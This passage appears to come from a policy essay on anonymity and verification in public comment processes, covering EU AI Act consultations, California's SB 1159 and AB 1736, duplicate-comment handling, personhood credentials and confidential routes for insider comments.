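The European Commission usually asks people to log in before they comment on its main consultation website, but lets them publish their contributions without their names. These contributions are confidential rather than anonymous. The Commission's late 2024 consultation on how to interpret the AI Act's definition of an AI system and its list of banned practices received nearly 400 replies, about 47% from industry and fewer than 6% (some two dozen) from individual citizens. Another consultation, for the EU's code of practice on general-purpose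 AI, drew about 430 submissions. The companies that make the models were also invited to separate workshops with the code's drafters.

Large organisations therefore had more opportunities to influence the European texts than individuals did. They also had lawyers, technical staff and time, so this doesn't show that their names made their arguments more persuasive. An agency could test the effect of names by removing them from a random half of the comments before staff summarise the comments, and comparing which suggestions from each half reach the people who write the rule.

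California's SB 1159, which the governor signed in September 2026, is a small example of how named groups can affect a law's text. It specifies that AI systems don't count as "persons" or "members of the public" who may comment on rules or request records. By a June hearing, 30 organisations had registered support, most of them local governments and associations of officials. Only two, Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition, had registered opposition, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026).

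The First Amendment Coalition objected that the bill could deter researchers and reporters who use AI to draft records requests. The bill's author agreed to an amendment that lets people use AI for their own dealings with government, and the final law includes it (GovBuddy, *SB 1159*, 2026). The committee said the change was mainly meant to protect people with disabilities, so the Coalition's objection may not have prompted it. But the change is consistent with the idea that a good argument can matter more than the number of people on each side.

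Opponents' other concern still applies: officials may have to question people to decide whether their comments came from a machine, even though California's open-meeting law lets people comment under an alias. The final law also protects the use of AI only if the "volume and frequency" are reasonably consistent with ordinary human participation, so a reporter who sends the same request to 400 cities might not be protected.

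### Remedies that don't need a name

Some problems with mass comments are only sorting problems. ACUS advised agencies to welcome a single comment with many signatures instead of thousands of copies, according to Next TV's *FCC Gets Federal Direction on Handling Bogus, Mass Comments*. ACUS also recommended software that groups duplicates. Revesz described one agency that used such software to reduce 300,000 comments to 30,000 distinct ones.

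Software that removes duplicate comments works only when the copies look alike. A language model can word every comment differently, so the software might keep all 300,000. An agency would then do better to group comments by argument. If 20,000 differently worded emails all say that heat pumps cost too much, staff can answer the point once, whoever wrote them.

SB 1159 lets California agencies check for AI with detection tools that another state law requires large AI developers to provide. The committee's analysis describes these as tools for audio, images and video, but most public comments are text. The new law also bans anyone from knowingly using AI to pretend that a real person contacted the government. The ban would not apply to someone who forged the same letters by hand or with an ordinary mailing program.

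A second California law, AB 1736, deals more directly with the underlying problem of false identities. It bars organisations that employ lobbyists from contacting state officials under a fake identity or using people's names without permission, according to a summary by the California State Assembly. The ban applies whether or not they use AI. In 2019, federal officials similarly suggested requiring commenters to declare that they weren't using someone else's identity, while still allowing anonymous comments. A declaration won't stop a determined forger, but it distinguishes commenting anonymously, which harms nobody, from using a stolen identity.

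Agencies could also send a confirmation link to the email address on each comment. This would stop a forger from using a stranger's real address, and would alert the stranger. It would do little against newly created addresses, and about a third of the net neutrality comments came from temporary or disposable email domains. The South Coast agency is considering a system to verify that every commenter is human. Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* reports a worry that stricter checks will put people off, partly because they fear the agency will leak their data. One planner interviewed for the article prefers to ask only for a postcode.

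### Proving that you are one person

A *personhood credential* would let someone prove they are a real person, and only one person, without giving a name. Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig, Shrey Jain and colleagues set out the idea in a 2024 paper. An issuer, such as a government office, first checks that an applicant exists and doesn't already have a credential. In one design, the applicant's phone then creates a secret number, and the issuer certifies it without seeing it.

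When the person comments in docket d, the phone calculates a tag:

t = H(s, d)

H is a *hash function*, which is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse. The phone sends the tag with a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows that the tag came from a certified secret without revealing which one. If the same person comments twice in one docket, both comments carry the same tag, and the agency can count them as one person's. The person's tag in another docket is completely different, so nobody can use it to follow them from one issue to the next. Even if the agency and the issuer compared their records, they could not use the tag to find the person's name.

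With such a system, the student who filed more than seven million net neutrality comments would have counted once. The broadband industry would have needed millions of people willing to use their credentials. But people can rent out their credentials, and at $5 each, 20,000 comments would cost a campaign $100,000, which a large company could afford. A credential also can't show that the holder wrote the comment, believes it or knows anything about the subject. People without identity documents might struggle to get one, and a dishonest issuer could issue credentials for people who don't exist.

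Since comments aren't votes, agencies may not need to count people this precisely. To learn what residents thought of gas heaters, the South Coast board could have polled 1,000 of them chosen at random. If they had all replied, the result would have been accurate to within about three percentage points. The board would learn less about public opinion from even 20,000 verified comments, because they would come only from people someone had persuaded to write.

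### Employees who can't sign

Requiring names would silence some of the people an AI regulator most needs to hear from. An engineer might know that a proposed definition of "safety incident" would miss the most common kind of failure at their company, which has filed a comment praising the definition. If the engineer disagrees under their own name, their manager and every future employer in a small industry can find the comment with a simple search. The engineer can still explain anonymously why the definition is too narrow.

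The difficulty comes when the engineer wants to say how often these failures happen. A personhood credential wouldn't help, because it doesn't show where someone works. The agency could offer a confidential route. One official would check the engineer's employment, ask follow-up questions and add a short statement to the docket, such as "an employee of a large AI developer reports that most failures of this kind go unrecorded". The AIWI survey has the same problem of confirming that people are insiders without exposing them. Planning Magazine mentions the similar idea of checking who people are in local consultations and then letting them comment without a name.

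The official would have to tell the engineer how far public-records law allows the agency to keep the name secret. Even if the agency keeps its promise, the employer could work out who wrote the comment, and a docket stays public for years. The engineer should therefore leave out details that only a few colleagues know.
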